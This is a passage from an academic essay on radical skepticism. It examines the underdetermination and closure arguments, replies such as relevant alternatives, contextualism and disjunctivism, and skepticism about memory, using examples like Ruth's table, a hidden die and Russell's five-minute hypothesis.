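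The skeptic might try a weaker principle. Her vat hypothesis is more than consistent with Ruth's experiences. It entails them, because it includes the statement that Ruth has exactly those experiences. An ordinary rival, such as the bare proposition that there is no table in the kitchen, is consistent with her experiences but does not entail them. So the skeptic could propose an entailment principle: if Y is incompatible with X and entails E, then Ruth's evidence does not favor X over Y. (Strictly, the principle has to be limited to rivals that could be true, since a contradiction entails everything.)

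Smith shows that this change does not help:

1. Suppose again that Ruth's evidence favors X over every proposition incompatible with X.
2. Suppose also that some proposition Y is incompatible with X but consistent with E.
3. Then "Y and E" could be true. It is incompatible with X, because Y is, and it entails E, because E is part of it.
4. By the entailment principle, Ruth's evidence does not favor X over "Y and E", which contradicts the supposition in step 1.
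5. So if the evidence favors X over every rival, no rival is consistent with E, and E entails X as before.

The constructed rival to Ruth's belief about the table is "I am having exactly these experiences, and there is no table." It entails her experiences without mentioning a brain or a computer. Anyone can construct a rival like this for any belief that goes beyond present experience, so the entailment principle allows no more justified beliefs than the consistency principle did.

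The die example gives a separate reason to reject both principles. All of Ruth's experiences are consistent with the die having landed on six, but her evidence favors a lower number. This is still true if a full description of her experiences is added to each hypothesis, because five of the six faces have a lower number. Smith makes the same point about testimony. If someone Ruth has no reason to doubt tells her that it is raining, she has support for believing it, although her experiences are consistent with a dry day.

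A radical skeptic may object that Ruth's support in the die case comes from her beliefs about dice, and that those beliefs are also unjustified. But the skeptic offered the principle as one a fallibilist could accept before reaching any skeptical conclusion. The principle loses that advantage if the skeptic can defend it against the die case only by assuming that nobody has justified beliefs about dice.

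### Whether a fallibilist skeptic can do better

Brueckner thought that a skeptic who appeals to sameness of evidence is only restating the point that the evidence does not entail the belief. Briesen denies that the argument rests on infallibilism, since the infallibility principle appears nowhere in it. He is right that fallibilists can accept the sameness lemma. But something has to connect the lemma to premise 2, and the most natural connection is the consistency principle, so Brueckner's suspicion was reasonable.

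Briesen also observes that premises can entail infallibilism even if no one has used infallibilism to support them. In any paradox, plausible premises lead to something incredible, and finding one more incredible consequence does not show which premise is false. This is a fair reply to someone who only points out that the premises entail infallibilism, but it does not answer the die example, which counts directly against the principles meant to support premise 2.

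So Briesen suggests two other ways to support the premise. One is a variant of the entailment principle, on which evidence cannot favor p over q if q entails that the person has that evidence and p does not. He illustrates it with someone whose only evidence about swans is that she has seen many white ones. Under this principle, her evidence can favor "most swans are white" over "most swans are black", since neither hypothesis entails that she would have these experiences. But it cannot favor "most swans are white" over "most swans are black, but she has seen only white ones". Briesen finds this second result intuitively correct.

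Tana objects that the variant proves too much. He thinks that if SH entails the evidence and p does not, then the evidence favors SH, and no reputable skeptic wants to argue that people are justified in believing they are brains in vats. But Briesen's principle implies only that the evidence does not favor p, so the evidence may favor neither hypothesis.

A more serious difficulty is that the two principles together rule out the kind of induction that Briesen wanted to allow. The woman who has seen only white swans knows that "most swans are black, but I have seen only white ones" is incompatible with most swans' being white. If her evidence does not favor the belief that most swans are white over this alternative, then by the comparative underdetermination principle it does not justify that belief. The die case is also a problem, because "it landed on six, and I am having exactly these experiences"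 entails Ruth's evidence and "it landed on a lower number" does not, but the second is still more reasonable to believe.

Briesen's more promising suggestion is that evidence cannot favor p over q if q causally explains the evidence at least as well as p does. This principle fits the case of the art historian, and Smith's construction does not turn it into infallibilism. On this principle, "I am having exactly these experiences, and there is no table" does not threaten Ruth's belief, because it does not explain why she has the experiences. The die is not a counterexample either, because the number behind the stove explains none of her experiences.

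The principle is false if explaining the evidence "at least as well" depends only on how well a hypothesis accounts for it. A cold and a rare tropical disease may both account perfectly for a patient's cough, but her doctor has good reason to favor the cold, because colds are common. If initial plausibility also counts, the skeptic must show that the vat hypothesis is initially as plausible as the ordinary view of the world. She cannot show this just by describing a vat that would produce Ruth's experiences, and those who think that tables best explain our experiences deny that she can show it at all.

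She might instead offer premise 2 as obvious, without deriving it from a principle. When two drivers give conflicting accounts of an accident, we can judge that the evidence favors neither without having a theory of evidence. Smith answers that the vat hypothesis is unlike the drivers' accounts because philosophers designed it to be consistent with all our experiences, and the rest of the story is "just filler". On his view, nobody has reason to accept premise 2 without also accepting the consistency principle. This seems a little hasty, because the computer in the story explains why Ruth has her experiences, which makes the vat hypothesis a more serious competitor than the bare denial that there is a table. But if that is why premise 2 seems obvious, the support for it again depends on whether the vat hypothesis is a good explanation.

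### Whether background evidence can count against the vat

Pritchard accepts that evidence can favor a proposition without entailing it, so he would presumably agree about the die. But he argues that the vat is a special case. Ruth might appeal to her background knowledge that nobody has the technology to keep a brain alive in a vat and feed it experiences. In a passage that Smith quotes from *Epistemic Angst*, Pritchard calls such an appeal "clearly inappropriate", because she would also believe that she had such reasons if she were a brain in a vat. The hypothesis calls all her background evidence into question, and Pritchard concludes that only evidence that entails p could favor p over SH.

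Smith replies that this explanation of "calls into question" only restates that SH is consistent with, or entails, how everything seems to Ruth. Pritchard still needs something like the consistency principle or the entailment principle to conclude that Ruth's knowledge of technology gives her no reason to reject SH. Smith does not rule out a better argument for premise 2, but he says that if someone finds one, the skeptic's case will depend mainly on that argument, and the comparison between p and SH will add little.

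One such argument would appeal to epistemic circularity. Ruth learned about the state of surgery by reading and listening, and SH implies that what she seems to see and hear is unreliable. Someone may hold, for reasons unrelated to entailment, that a source cannot provide evidence of its own trustworthiness. Dodd's *Evidentialism and skeptical arguments* examines several ways to support the skeptic's key premise, and Tana quotes a principle of Dodd's that expresses this idea about sources. According to the principle, if a source's report that p does not guarantee that p is true, the report favors p over not-p only to the extent that the person has independent justification for thinking the source reliable.

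This principle allows testimony about the rain to count as long as Ruth has some independent reason to trust the speaker, so it is less demanding than infallibilism, at least initially. Tana objects that it assumes a contested view about which justification has to come first. He adds that the independent justification will come from some source, which will need independent support unless it is infallible. On his view, the skeptic therefore ends up with either infallibilism or a regress. The principle also resembles Steup's requirement of evidence of reliability, and someone who rejects that requirement for perceptual beliefs will see no more reason to accept Dodd's principle.

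In *How not to Argue from Science to Skepticism*, Maitzen (2014) thinks the skeptic faces a dilemma about background assumptions. A trail in a cloud chamber confirms that an electron passed only if we assume nobody scratched the glass or spoiled the photographic plate. Likewise, Ruth's experience confirms that there is a table only if we assume she is not a brain in a vat. If the skeptic admits that experience confirms ordinary beliefs on such assumptions, she gives up premise 2. If she says it never confirms them at all, Maitzen thinks her argument is a disguised form of infallibilism.

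The skeptic could instead grant that Ruth's experience would favor the table if Ruth were justified in assuming that she is not in a vat, but deny that anyone is justified in assuming this. This objection would not depend on a demand for entailment. Scientists can often check their assumptions. Maitzen mentions that particle physicists near Geneva got their predicted collision energies to match the observed ones only after allowing for the tides in the lake and a passing train. Ruth has no comparable way to check whether she is in a vat. But the skeptic still has to show that the assumption needs evidence of its own before experience can support anything. Philosophers who think that experience justifies beliefs directly deny this, as do those who think that we may rely on the assumption without evidence.

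### Who has to give the reasons

Tana, in *Closure, Underdetermination, and the Peculiarity of Skeptical Scenarios*, reads premise 2 more modestly. On his reading, the skeptic claims that Ruth's evidence fails to favor the table "unless proven otherwise", not that it could never do so. The skeptic leaves her opponents free to supply the missing reasons and suspends judgment until they do.

In his 2023 paper, Tana uses a related idea to answer the charge of infallibilism. He quotes Vogel's later remark that the skeptic's complaint is that "we have, at bottom, no reasons for our choice at all," not that our reasons fall short of certainty. Tana compares the ordinary believer with Jeanne, a visitor to a physics laboratory who looks at some particle tracks and believes photons made them, although she cannot tell such tracks from others. Even if she is right, her belief is arbitrary. He thinks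 all our perceptual beliefs are open to the same criticism until we can say, without arguing in a circle, what makes perceptual evidence good evidence.

This describes a skeptic who is not an infallibilist, but it gives her opponents no reason to agree with her. Jeanne's belief is arbitrary because she lacks a skill that physicists have. Her evidence is poor whether or not anyone has raised or answered a philosophical question about it. Ruth, by contrast, can recognize tables as well as anyone. Her experience may favor the table over the vat even though philosophers have not shown why, just as a child's evidence about the hidden die does not depend on whether anyone has explained probability to her.

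The skeptic could reply that evidence gives no support unless someone can defend it. Tana says he is asking for a defense of perceptual beliefs as a type, not for an argument from Ruth each time she sees a table. This avoids the absurd result that a person must reason about her evidence whenever she forms a belief. But it still makes Ruth's justification depend on whether a defense is available, which is far more contentious than requiring a belief to be better supported than its rivals.

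A successful argument for premise 2 must count against Ruth's belief about the table without also ruling out her belief that the hidden die probably did not land on six. The skeptic could do this by arguing that the vat hypothesis explains Ruth's experiences equally well, or that perception needs independent support. Neither claim follows merely from the fact that a brain in a vat could have her experiences. Vogel points out that ordinary beliefs might have more merit than SH because, for example, they are better explanations or are basic beliefs that need no support from others. The skeptic must rule out all such reasons before claiming a tie.

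## How the argument differs from the argument from closure

Much recent work on skepticism concerns a neighboring argument, which relies on the closure principle and does not mention favoring. Let SH now be the hypothesis that Ruth is a handless brain in a vat with exactly her present experiences. The skeptic argues:

1. If Ruth is justified in believing that she has hands, she is justified in believing that she is not a handless brain in a vat.
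2. Ruth is not justified in believing that she is not a handless brain in a vat.
3. So Ruth is not justified in believing that she has hands.

Premise 1 applies the closure principle: if a person is justified in believing p, and knows that p entails q, she is justified in believing q. People rely on closure all the time. Boult (2013), in *Epistemic Principles and Sceptical Arguments*, imagines a detective who knows that the butler was in the garden at the time, and that someone in the garden could not have been in the kitchen, where the crime happened. It would be strange to admit that she knows all this but deny that she can know the butler was not in the kitchen.

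The closure principle would be false without the condition that the person knows about the entailment. Every proposition entails every logical truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and some logical truths are too complicated for anyone to understand. But Ruth meets this condition, because it is obvious to her that if she has hands, she is not a handless brain, so the skeptic can still apply the principle to her.

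An opponent who accepts premise 1 can also reason the other way, from the claim that Ruth has hands to the conclusion that SH is false. The skeptic therefore needs independent support for premise 2.

### Closure and favoring

To compare closure with the comparative underdetermination principle, Tana states closure in terms of evidence: if evidence E justifies p, and the person knows that p and q are incompatible, then E justifies not-q. The comparative principle follows from this in a few steps:

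1. Suppose that E justifies p, and that Ruth knows p and q are incompatible.
2. By closure, E also justifies not-q.
3. If E justifies believing that p is true and that q is false, then E makes p more reasonable to believe than q.
4. So E favors p over q.

Anyone who rejects the comparative principle must therefore reject this form of closure. The usual form is less demanding because it requires only that Ruth be justified in believing not-q, whatever the source of her justification. If she had a default right, not based on evidence, to assume that she is not in a vat, the usual form could hold even if her experience did not favor her having hands over her being in a vat. Briesen also doubts that closure for *knowledge* entails the comparative principle.

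The converse is harder to establish because favoring is weaker than justification. Suppose the detective has three suspects for another crime, exactly one of whom is guilty. On her evidence, the probability of guilt is 0.5 for Adams, 0.3 for Baker and 0.2 for Clark. The evidence favors Adams's guilt over Baker's, but it does not justify her in ruling Baker out.

This example does not refute closure, since the evidence does not justify believing that Adams is guilty either. But it shows why the comparative principle seems too weak to yield closure. If evidence justifies p, the principle implies only that the evidence favors p over q, and evidence can do that without justifying not-q. Closure would follow if justification were just high probability, because q is false whenever p is true, so not-q is at least as probable as p. But that argument relies on the mathematics of probability, not the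 comparative principle, and a philosopher who denies closure will not accept that account of justification.

The closure argument uses a stronger principle than the underdetermination argument, but it lets the skeptic make a weaker claim about Ruth's evidence. Stewart Cohen made this point in 1998 by supposing that the evidence gives an ordinary proposition a probability of 0.5 and the skeptical hypothesis (SH) a probability of 0.4. The evidence then favors the ordinary proposition over SH, so the skeptic's comparative premise is false. But not-SH has a probability of only 0.6, so the skeptic can still plausibly say that Ruth is not justified in believing it. Tana calls the comparative premise the less committal of the two, but it seems to be the more committal one, because it is a stronger claim that evidence fails to favor a belief at all than that it favors the belief too weakly.

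### Which argument is more basic

Brueckner thought the closure argument depended on the underdetermination argument. He held that the skeptic should explain why Ruth is not justified in believing that she is not in a vat by saying that her evidence does not favor this belief over SH. But a skeptic who can say that can also say that Ruth's evidence does not favor her having hands over SH, and so can reach the skeptical conclusion without closure. In a footnote, Brueckner added that the closure and underdetermination principles are equivalent, at least for skeptical hypotheses.

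Whether closure is superfluous depends on whether the skeptic can support premise 2 in some other way. One option is Nozick's sensitivity condition, that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Ruth's belief that she is not in a vat does not meet this condition, because she would still believe it if she were in one.

Brueckner replied with an example of a vat whose nutrients make the brain suspend judgment about whatever its experiences suggest. Such a brain would not falsely believe that it was somewhere else, but Brueckner thought Ruth still could not know that she was not one. He concluded that the quality of her evidence is what matters. Boult objects that Ruth can know she is not in that vat by noticing that she is not suspending judgment, but he still sides with Brueckner. He suggests that we think Ruth would go on believing that she was not in an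 ordinary vat, even if she were in one, because her evidence would be the same there.

Brueckner also objected that the sensitivity condition conflicts with closure, so the skeptic cannot use both. Briesen answers that they conflict only if sensitivity is enough for knowledge, either alone or with some easily met conditions. A skeptic can treat sensitivity as one requirement among several and hold that Ruth's belief about her hands fails to meet another.

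Cohen traced premise 2 to a different principle, that a person's evidence does not justify rejecting a hypothesis that would explain it. Boult responds with a dilemma. If the quality of the explanation matters, people may already sense that the vat hypothesis explains their experience badly, so Cohen's principle does not account for the immediate appeal of premise 2. If "explain" means only that everything would appear the same if the hypothesis were true, Boult thinks the principle just restates underdetermination.

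The second half of this dilemma seems too quick. Smith considers the principle that a person cannot know X if not-X entails her experiences. On its own, this principle allows Ruth to know that she has hands, because the proposition that she has no hands does not entail her experiences. The corresponding principle about favoring led to infallibilism once we combined it with the comparative principle. A skeptic who uses Smith's principle to support premise 2 therefore needs closure to infer that Ruth cannot know she has hands from the claim that she cannot know she is not in a vat.

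Still, a fallibilist who accepts closure has good reason to reject Smith's principle, because closure and the principle together imply that Ruth does not know she has hands. If she knew that she has hands, then by closure she could also know that "I have exactly these experiences and no hands" is false. But this rival, which has the same form as the one in Smith's proof about favoring, entails her experiences, so by Smith's principle she cannot know that it is false. Smith does not say that a skeptic who uses the principle begs the question, but he considers the principle contentious and sees no reason for non-skeptics to accept it.

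Briesen sketches a more promising argument for premise 2, without endorsing it. All evidence is either empirical or non-empirical. Non-empirical evidence cannot show that Ruth is not in a vat, because that is a fact about her place in the world, which she can learn only by looking. Empirical evidence comes from a procedure, such as looking or running a test, and it is no stronger than her independent reason to think that she carried out the procedure rather than hallucinated it. So she would already need justification for believing that she is not a hallucinating brain in a vat. If all justification comes from evidence, she has none for that belief.

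Boult suspects that the part of Briesen's argument about empirical evidence tacitly relies on underdetermination. But Briesen supports that part by saying that Ruth would be relying on the proposition she wants to establish, which is a worry about circularity and involves no comparison between hypotheses. Many steps in the argument are disputable, but it is still enough to cast doubt on the claim that a closure skeptic *must* appeal to underdetermination.

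Cohen reversed Brueckner's ranking, arguing that any refutation of the closure argument also refutes the underdetermination argument. This is plausible if the refutation shows that Ruth's evidence justifies her in denying SH, because the evidence would then normally favor her having hands over SH. Tana's example is an exception. A person's evidence justifies her in denying both that her body temperature is 45°C and that it is 50°C, since either would have killed her, but it favors neither over the other. Cohen set such cases aside by assuming that the evidence does not justify denying the ordinary belief. This assumption is reasonable, because a skeptic with evidence that Ruth has no hands would not need a philosophical argument.

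Cohen's claim is less convincing, however, if the refutation rejects closure. As Tana objects, Cohen's derivation here assumes that Ruth's evidence justifies her belief about her hands. That assumption contradicts the conclusion of every skeptical argument, so deriving a contradiction from it does not show a special connection between these two arguments.

Tana also defends Brueckner's claim of equivalence by contrasting skeptical hypotheses with scientific ones. Some astronomers explain the unexpected speeds of stars in the outer parts of galaxies by unseen matter, and others by a change to the laws of gravity. The speeds support both theories, and the total evidence can favor unseen matter without justifying belief in it. Tana thinks this cannot happen with SH, because any piece of evidence is neutral if SH can account for it and refutes SH if it can't. Evidence that favored Ruth's having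 hands over SH would therefore also justify her in rejecting SH.

The problem is the claim that evidence is neutral whenever SH can account for it, which non-skeptics deny for the same reason they deny that Ruth's evidence about the hidden die is neutral. Tana discusses a possible counterexample, in which God orders a person to draw one of a hundred balls. One ball puts her in a skeptical scenario, and the other ninety-nine change nothing. After the draw, her evidence seems to favor the normal world, and with less generous odds it could favor that world without justifying belief in it. Tana replies that the person can no longer rely on her memory of the odds, and that if she could, this would not be a case of *radical* skepticism. But this reply makes neutral evidence part of the definition of a radical skeptical scenario. A skeptic who accepts the definition has to show that the vat hypothesis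 meets it, which is again the disputed premise of the comparative argument.

Pritchard treats the two arguments as separate problems with different sources. The closure argument relies on the idea that there is no limit in principle to what we can rationally evaluate, so we can keep deducing until we reach the denial of SH. The underdetermination argument relies on a supposed weakness in our reasons. He points out that our reasons might favor an everyday belief only marginally, which would answer the underdetermination argument but not the closure argument. This seems right, and a marginal advantage would also be too little to show that the everyday belief is justified.

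### Denying closure

Not all of the well-known replies to the closure argument also work against the underdetermination argument. The most direct reply is to reject closure. In Dretske's 1970 example, a father at the zoo sees some striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras" and tells his son that they are zebras. If they are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo has disguised. But the father's evidence is how the animals look and what the sign says, and both would be the same if the animals were disguised mules. Dretske concludes that the father can know they are zebras without knowing that they are not disguised mules. In the same way, Ruth could know that she has hands without knowing that she is not in a vat.

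The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that closure does not require the *same* evidence to support both beliefs. The father may have other grounds for believing that the animals are not disguised mules. He might know, for instance, that zoos rarely go to such trouble to deceive people, and he may need knowledge of this kind before the animals' appearance can justify his belief that they are zebras.

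If Dretske is right, the effect on the comparative argument depends on whether the father's evidence favors zebras over disguised mules. If it does not, as Dretske's remark that the mules have "neutralized" it suggests, Dretske must reject the comparative principle as well as closure. He would have to say that the father is justified in believing that the animals are zebras, although the father's evidence makes this no more reasonable than believing that they are disguised mules. That is much harder to accept than a failure of closure. If the evidence does favor zebras, the comparative principle can stand, but we still need a reason to think that Ruth's evidence favors her having hands over her being a brain in a vat, and denying closure does not supply one. Pritchard presses this point by asking how everyday beliefs could be rationally grounded knowledge if our reasons do not favor them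 over skeptical alternatives.

Nozick's theory gives a more systematic reason to reject closure. He held that a person knows p when p is true, she believes it, she would believe it if it were true, and she would not believe it if it were false. If Ruth had lost her hands in an accident, she would have noticed, so her belief that she has them can meet these conditions. Her belief that she is not in a vat does not meet them, for the reason given above. In *The Default View of Perceptual Reasons*, Schönbaumsfeld (2017) quotes Nozick's admission that "the sceptic would be right" if knowledge were closed under known entailment.

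However, sensitivity seems too strong a requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Vogel's example of someone who leaves a glass of iced lemonade in the hot sun and remembers it half an hour later. She seems to know that it is no longer ice-cold. But if some bizarre accident had kept it cold, she would still have believed it had warmed up.

Even if Nozick were right about knowledge, his conditions do not include justification, so the radical skeptic's conclusion about justification would be untouched.

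### Relevant alternatives

Dretske's example suggests a less drastic idea, that the father need not worry about disguised mules unless something makes them a serious possibility. Stine (1976), in *Skepticism, Relevant Alternatives, and Deductive Closure*, endorses the view that being able to rule out the alternatives relevant in the context is enough to know p.

Closure fails on one version that Smith describes, where the negation of a proposition is always relevant to it and nobody can rule out an alternative that entails her experiences. SH is then relevant to Ruth's belief that SH is false, so she cannot know that it is false. But SH can be irrelevant to her belief that she has hands, so she can know that she has them. Stine does not treat the negation as always relevant, so Ruth can know that SH is false without ruling it out, and closure can hold.

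Unlike a bare denial of closure, this approach can address the comparative argument, because it supports the reply illustrated earlier by the zebra and the crocodile, that evidence need not favor a belief over remote possibilities such as SH. Pritchard, in *Sosa on scepticism and the background*, sees the attraction of saying that we need no specific reason to assume that irrelevant possibilities are false. Knowledge can be fallible, so it should not require us to rule out every possible error, and radical skeptical scenarios look like the best candidates for irrelevance.

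It is hard to say what makes SH irrelevant. If it is irrelevant because there are no brains in vats anywhere near Ruth, then it is relevant for her envatted twin. The twin would then lack justification for beliefs based on exactly the same experiences, which conflicts with the intuition that the two are equally reasonable. If SH is irrelevant because we have good reason to dismiss it, then our justification depends on that reason, and we need to know what it is. If SH is irrelevant because nobody in an ordinary conversation has mentioned it, then mentioning it might be enough to make it relevant.

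### Contextualism

Contextualists accept that consequence. They hold that what a sentence about knowledge or justification expresses depends on the speaker's context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "justified" with "tall". A speaker can correctly call a fifth-grader tall even though the child would be very short for a professional basketball player. Similarly, to call a belief justified is to say that its degree of justification is above a threshold, and the threshold rises when people discuss skepticism. "Ruth is justified in believing that she has hands" may therefore be false in a philosophy seminar. At breakfast, both that sentence and "Ruth is justified in believing that she is not in a vat" may be true. Closure holds in each setting as long as the threshold stays the same.

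According to contextualism, premise 2 of the closure argument is true in philosophical discussions of skepticism but false in everyday conversation. Keith DeRose and others count it in contextualism's favor that it explains the premise's appeal without overturning everyday claims. Smith is unimpressed because he suspects that people find the premise intuitive only to the extent that they accept questionable general principles about evidence. The encyclopedia also raises the problem that the radical skeptic thinks Ruth has no justification at all for rejecting SH. Lowering the threshold helps only if she has some, and contextualism provides no argument that she does.

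Pritchard (2018) argues in *Contextualism and radical scepticism* that standard contextualism makes some progress against the closure argument but fails against the underdetermination argument. On a threshold model of justification, evidence supports propositions to various degrees, and a belief counts as justified when its support reaches the threshold. Changing the threshold doesn't change how much support each proposition has, and the skeptic's comparative premise implies that Ruth's having hands has no more support than SH. So if we lower the threshold far enough for her belief that she has hands to count as justified, she would count as equally justified in believing that she is a handless brain in a vat.

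The same is true of the related view that how much justification a belief needs depends on how much is at stake for the person. A faint memory of orange juice in the fridge may be enough to justify someone who is merely thirsty in believing the juice is there, but not a diabetic who urgently needs sugar. The stakes do not change which of two hypotheses the evidence favors.

A contextualist can do better by letting context determine what *kind* of support people have. On the version Pritchard calls rational support contextualism, "Ruth sees that she has hands" can be true in everyday contexts. Seeing that she has hands guarantees that she has them, so this support favors her having hands over SH, at least while nobody is discussing skepticism.

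This brings the view close to disjunctivism, which credits Ruth with such support whatever the conversation is about. Pritchard finds a standoff between the two views, because rational support contextualism is better placed to answer the closure argument and disjunctivism the underdetermination argument. He takes this as a sign that we should not expect one treatment to handle both. In *Epistemic Angst*, he combines disjunctivism with an account of the limits of rational evaluation that he finds in Wittgenstein. Ashton, in *Undercutting Underdetermination-Based Scepticism*, accepts most of Pritchard's conditions for a good reply but thinks some form of Wittgensteinian contextualism is the most promising way to meet them.

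## The argument applied to memory

Ruth seems to remember eating porridge three hours ago, but she could have the same apparent memory even if she had eaten nothing. The skeptic can therefore apply the argument about the table to her belief about breakfast. Memory also raises its own difficulties, because it sustains many beliefs without any accompanying experience and because nobody can think through an argument without relying on it.

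### What memory beliefs rest on

When Ruth thinks about breakfast, she pictures the bowl and has a sense of having been there. This is episodic memory, or memory for events in one's own life. Semantic memory is memory for facts and need not involve a picture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* gives the example of someone who remembers that he was born in a hospital but does not remember being born there.

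If someone asks Ruth where Lima is, it seems to her that Lima is in Peru, much as it seems to her that there is a table in front of her. She has long forgotten where she learned this, so the seeming may be the only evidence she has left. Most people would still call her belief justified. Philosophers call the task of explaining why it is justified "the problem of forgotten evidence."

Ruth wasn't thinking about Lima until someone asked her about it, but she presumably already believed that it is in Peru. Most of anyone's beliefs are stored like this, and it is hard to say what evidence supports them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes several proposals. One is that Ruth's evidence is her disposition to recall the fact when the question comes up. Another is that she needs no present evidence, because memory preserves the justification she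 had when she learned it. Matthew Frise has argued that, on a leading theory of belief, nobody has stored beliefs, because human memory does not keep information in the way they would require. If so, there are no stored beliefs to justify, but people also lack most of the beliefs they think they have.

### The argument from apparent memory

For the porridge, the inferential version of the argument runs as follows:

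1. Evidence that does not entail a belief justifies it only if the believer can infer the belief from it by good reasoning (the inferential underdetermination principle).
2. Ruth's belief that she ate porridge rests noninferentially on her apparent memory of eating it.
3. If that belief is justified, its justification depends on the apparent memory.
4. Ruth's having the apparent memory does not entail that she ate porridge.
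5. Ruth is not able to infer by good reasoning, from the fact that she has the apparent memory, that she ate porridge.
6. So Ruth's belief that she ate porridge is unjustified.

Premise 4 requires only that false memories are possible. Disjunctivists can reply, as they do about perception, that Ruth has better evidence in the good case, namely the fact that she *remembers* eating porridge. Milburn and Moon, in *Two Forms of Memory Knowledge and Epistemological Disjunctivism*, think disjunctivism is as well supported for memory experiences as for perception, but they reject it for stored knowledge. If they are right, this reply would not protect what Ruth knew about Lima before anyone asked.

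To make the inference in premise 5, Ruth would need a linking claim, such as that her apparent memories are mostly accurate. She can think of many times her memory turned out to be right, but she knows about those times only by remembering them. Physical traces don't help either. She can treat the dirty bowl in the sink as a sign of breakfast only if she has justified beliefs about how bowls get dirty, and she has those through memory.

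In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell considers the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, complete with people who have false memories. That world could also have begun with tree rings, rusty cars, ruins in Rome and a dirty bowl in Ruth's sink. Everything Ruth could inspect now would look just as it does, so these traces do little to prove that the world is older than five minutes.

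A skeptic who prefers the comparative argument can claim that Ruth's evidence does not favor her belief over this hypothesis. Refuting Russell's exact version would not answer the skeptic, because the world might instead have begun six minutes ago, or it might be as old as it seems and only its inhabitants might be new. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that ordinary beliefs about the past must explain our evidence better than all such hypotheses taken together, not just better than each one. Many individually improbable hypotheses can have a high combined probability, just as each lottery ticket will probably lose although one will win.

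Russell's hypothesis does not threaten every memory belief. If the world began five minutes ago, it could have begun with Lima already in Peru, and Ruth's belief about Lima would be true. To challenge that belief, the comparative skeptic needs a different hypothesis, in which Ruth's memories of geography are false. The inferential skeptic does not need one, since people sometimes seem to remember things that are false. Before anyone asks about Lima, however, Ruth does not seem to remember anything about it, so the argument lacks its starting point. If her evidence is a disposition to recall, the skeptic can reply that a person may be disposed to recall something false. If she has no present evidence at all, the skeptic must add that a belief without present evidence is unjustified.

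Anyone who thinks that memory preserves justification will deny both this addition and premise 3. On that view, Ruth's belief was justified at breakfast because she saw the porridge, and it is still justified now because memory has kept it. Her justification would then date from breakfast, and her present apparent memory might add nothing to it.

This view has odd consequences for people without a past. Frise uses an example of this kind against epistemic conservatism, the view that believing something gives a person some reason to go on believing it. He imagines a demon who creates Vic, an exact mental duplicate of an ordinary man, Ric. At the first moment of his existence, Vic has no earlier beliefs, so conservatism does not explain how his stored beliefs could be justified. A moment later it does explain this, even if nothing in his mind has changed. Conservatives can accept this result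 or add another source of justification for Vic's first moment. But the example shows a drawback of making justification depend on the past. Ruth would be justified if her past was roughly as she thinks, but a newly created twin with the same apparent memories might not be.

Russell himself gave the practical answer that people cannot help trusting their memories and that doing so works. This may make it sensible to keep trusting memory, but it is not evidence that Ruth had breakfast, and even the claim that trusting memory *has worked* is a claim about the past.

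### Reasoning takes time

A skeptic about memory has to rely on memory while she argues, whereas a skeptic about perception can set perception aside. Tyler Burge wrote that "Any reasoning in time must rely on memory", because someone who reaches a conclusion is usually no longer thinking about the evidence for the earlier steps. When Ruth adds up a long bill, for example, she relies on totals she worked out earlier. Frise and McCain (2020) point out in *Forgetting memory skepticism* that a reader needs memory even to finish a sentence, since she has to remember its beginning until she reaches the end.

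Doubt about memory is hard to confine to beliefs about the past. Ruth's belief that there is a table depends on memory too, because she learned long ago what tables are. So do her beliefs about what other people tell her, since she has to remember what their words mean. Richard Fumerton considers the problem more fundamental than skepticism about the external world or induction, because solutions to those problems assume that skepticism about memory can be answered. Yet it has received much less attention. C. I. Lewis called this neglect "a bit of a scandal" in 1946, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, little has changed.

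The relevant-alternatives reply to skepticism looks less promising for memory than for perception. Sven Bernecker applies it to memory and treats Russell's hypothesis as ordinarily irrelevant. On this approach, to know that Plato taught Aristotle, a person need only rule out alternatives such as that Socrates alone taught him. She can do this because she knows that Socrates died years before Aristotle was born. But she knows that from memory too, which is the source the skeptic has questioned, whereas the father in Dretske's zoo could at least look harder at the animals.

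Using memory to follow an argument, though, is different from using a claim about memory as a premise. Someone who proves a theorem holds the earlier lines in mind, but "my memory is reliable" is not one of the lines. So an argument that memory is reliable does not have to include its conclusion among its premises. This may not satisfy a skeptic, who can ask why the person at the last line is entitled to think she established the first. If she answers that she remembers doing so, she is giving memory as a reason.

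### Whether memory keeps what it receives

A false memory belief can arise in two ways. Suppose Ruth's sister told her that the bakery closes at six when it closes at five, and Ruth still believes her a year later. Ruth's memory has preserved the belief accurately, but the belief was false when she formed it. If her sister had said "five" and Ruth now remembered "six", her memory would have introduced the error. Frise and McCain call memory conditionally reliable if it tends to yield true beliefs when the beliefs that go into it are true. They argue that most discussions of memory skepticism have ignored this property and considered only whether memory produces mostly true beliefs overall.

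They set out a skeptical argument about it, which in substance is this:

- **M1.** If a person has an undefeated reason to doubt that memory is conditionally reliable, in the sense of a reason to think that it is not, then her memory beliefs are unjustified.
- **M2.** If there is no noncircular reason to think that memory has this property, then she has an undefeated reason to think that it lacks it.
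- **M3.** There is no noncircular reason to think that memory has it.

It follows that no memory belief is justified.

M2 is a strong premise. If Ruth has no evidence about whether a stranger is honest, that doesn't give her a reason to think him a liar. Likewise, lacking support for memory might only require her to be neutral about whether it is trustworthy. The underdetermination argument does not need M2, because its premises are that memory beliefs require good reasoning from apparent memories to the past and that Ruth has no such reasoning. A skeptic could also rewrite M1 so that memory beliefs are unjustified unless the person has a reason to think memory conditionally reliable. But Steup defended the same kind of requirement for perception, and this one faces the same objections.

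Frise and McCain reject the argument in two ways. First, they offer an explanatory defense of memory, which they think is noncircular because it uses memory only to follow the reasoning. If they are right, M3 is false. Second, they argue that memory is so fundamental that any defense of it must use it, and that unavoidable circularity is not a reason for doubt. If so, M2 is false. They are right that unavoidable circularity does not count against memory, but a skeptic who asks for positive support can grant this, since it does not support memory either.

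In a footnote, they also mention that someone could check one kind of memory against another, since psychologists distinguish several memory systems. Ruth might test her episodic memory using facts stored in semantic memory. This would avoid using a memory system to confirm its own reliability, but the radical skeptic doubts all the systems at once.

Even a proof that memory is conditionally reliable would not rule out Russell's hypothesis. As Frise and McCain acknowledge, the memories of people created five minutes ago could work perfectly from then on, preserving the false beliefs they started with. To defend Ruth's belief about the porridge, we also need a reason to think that what her memory first stored was true.

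### Memories that people construct

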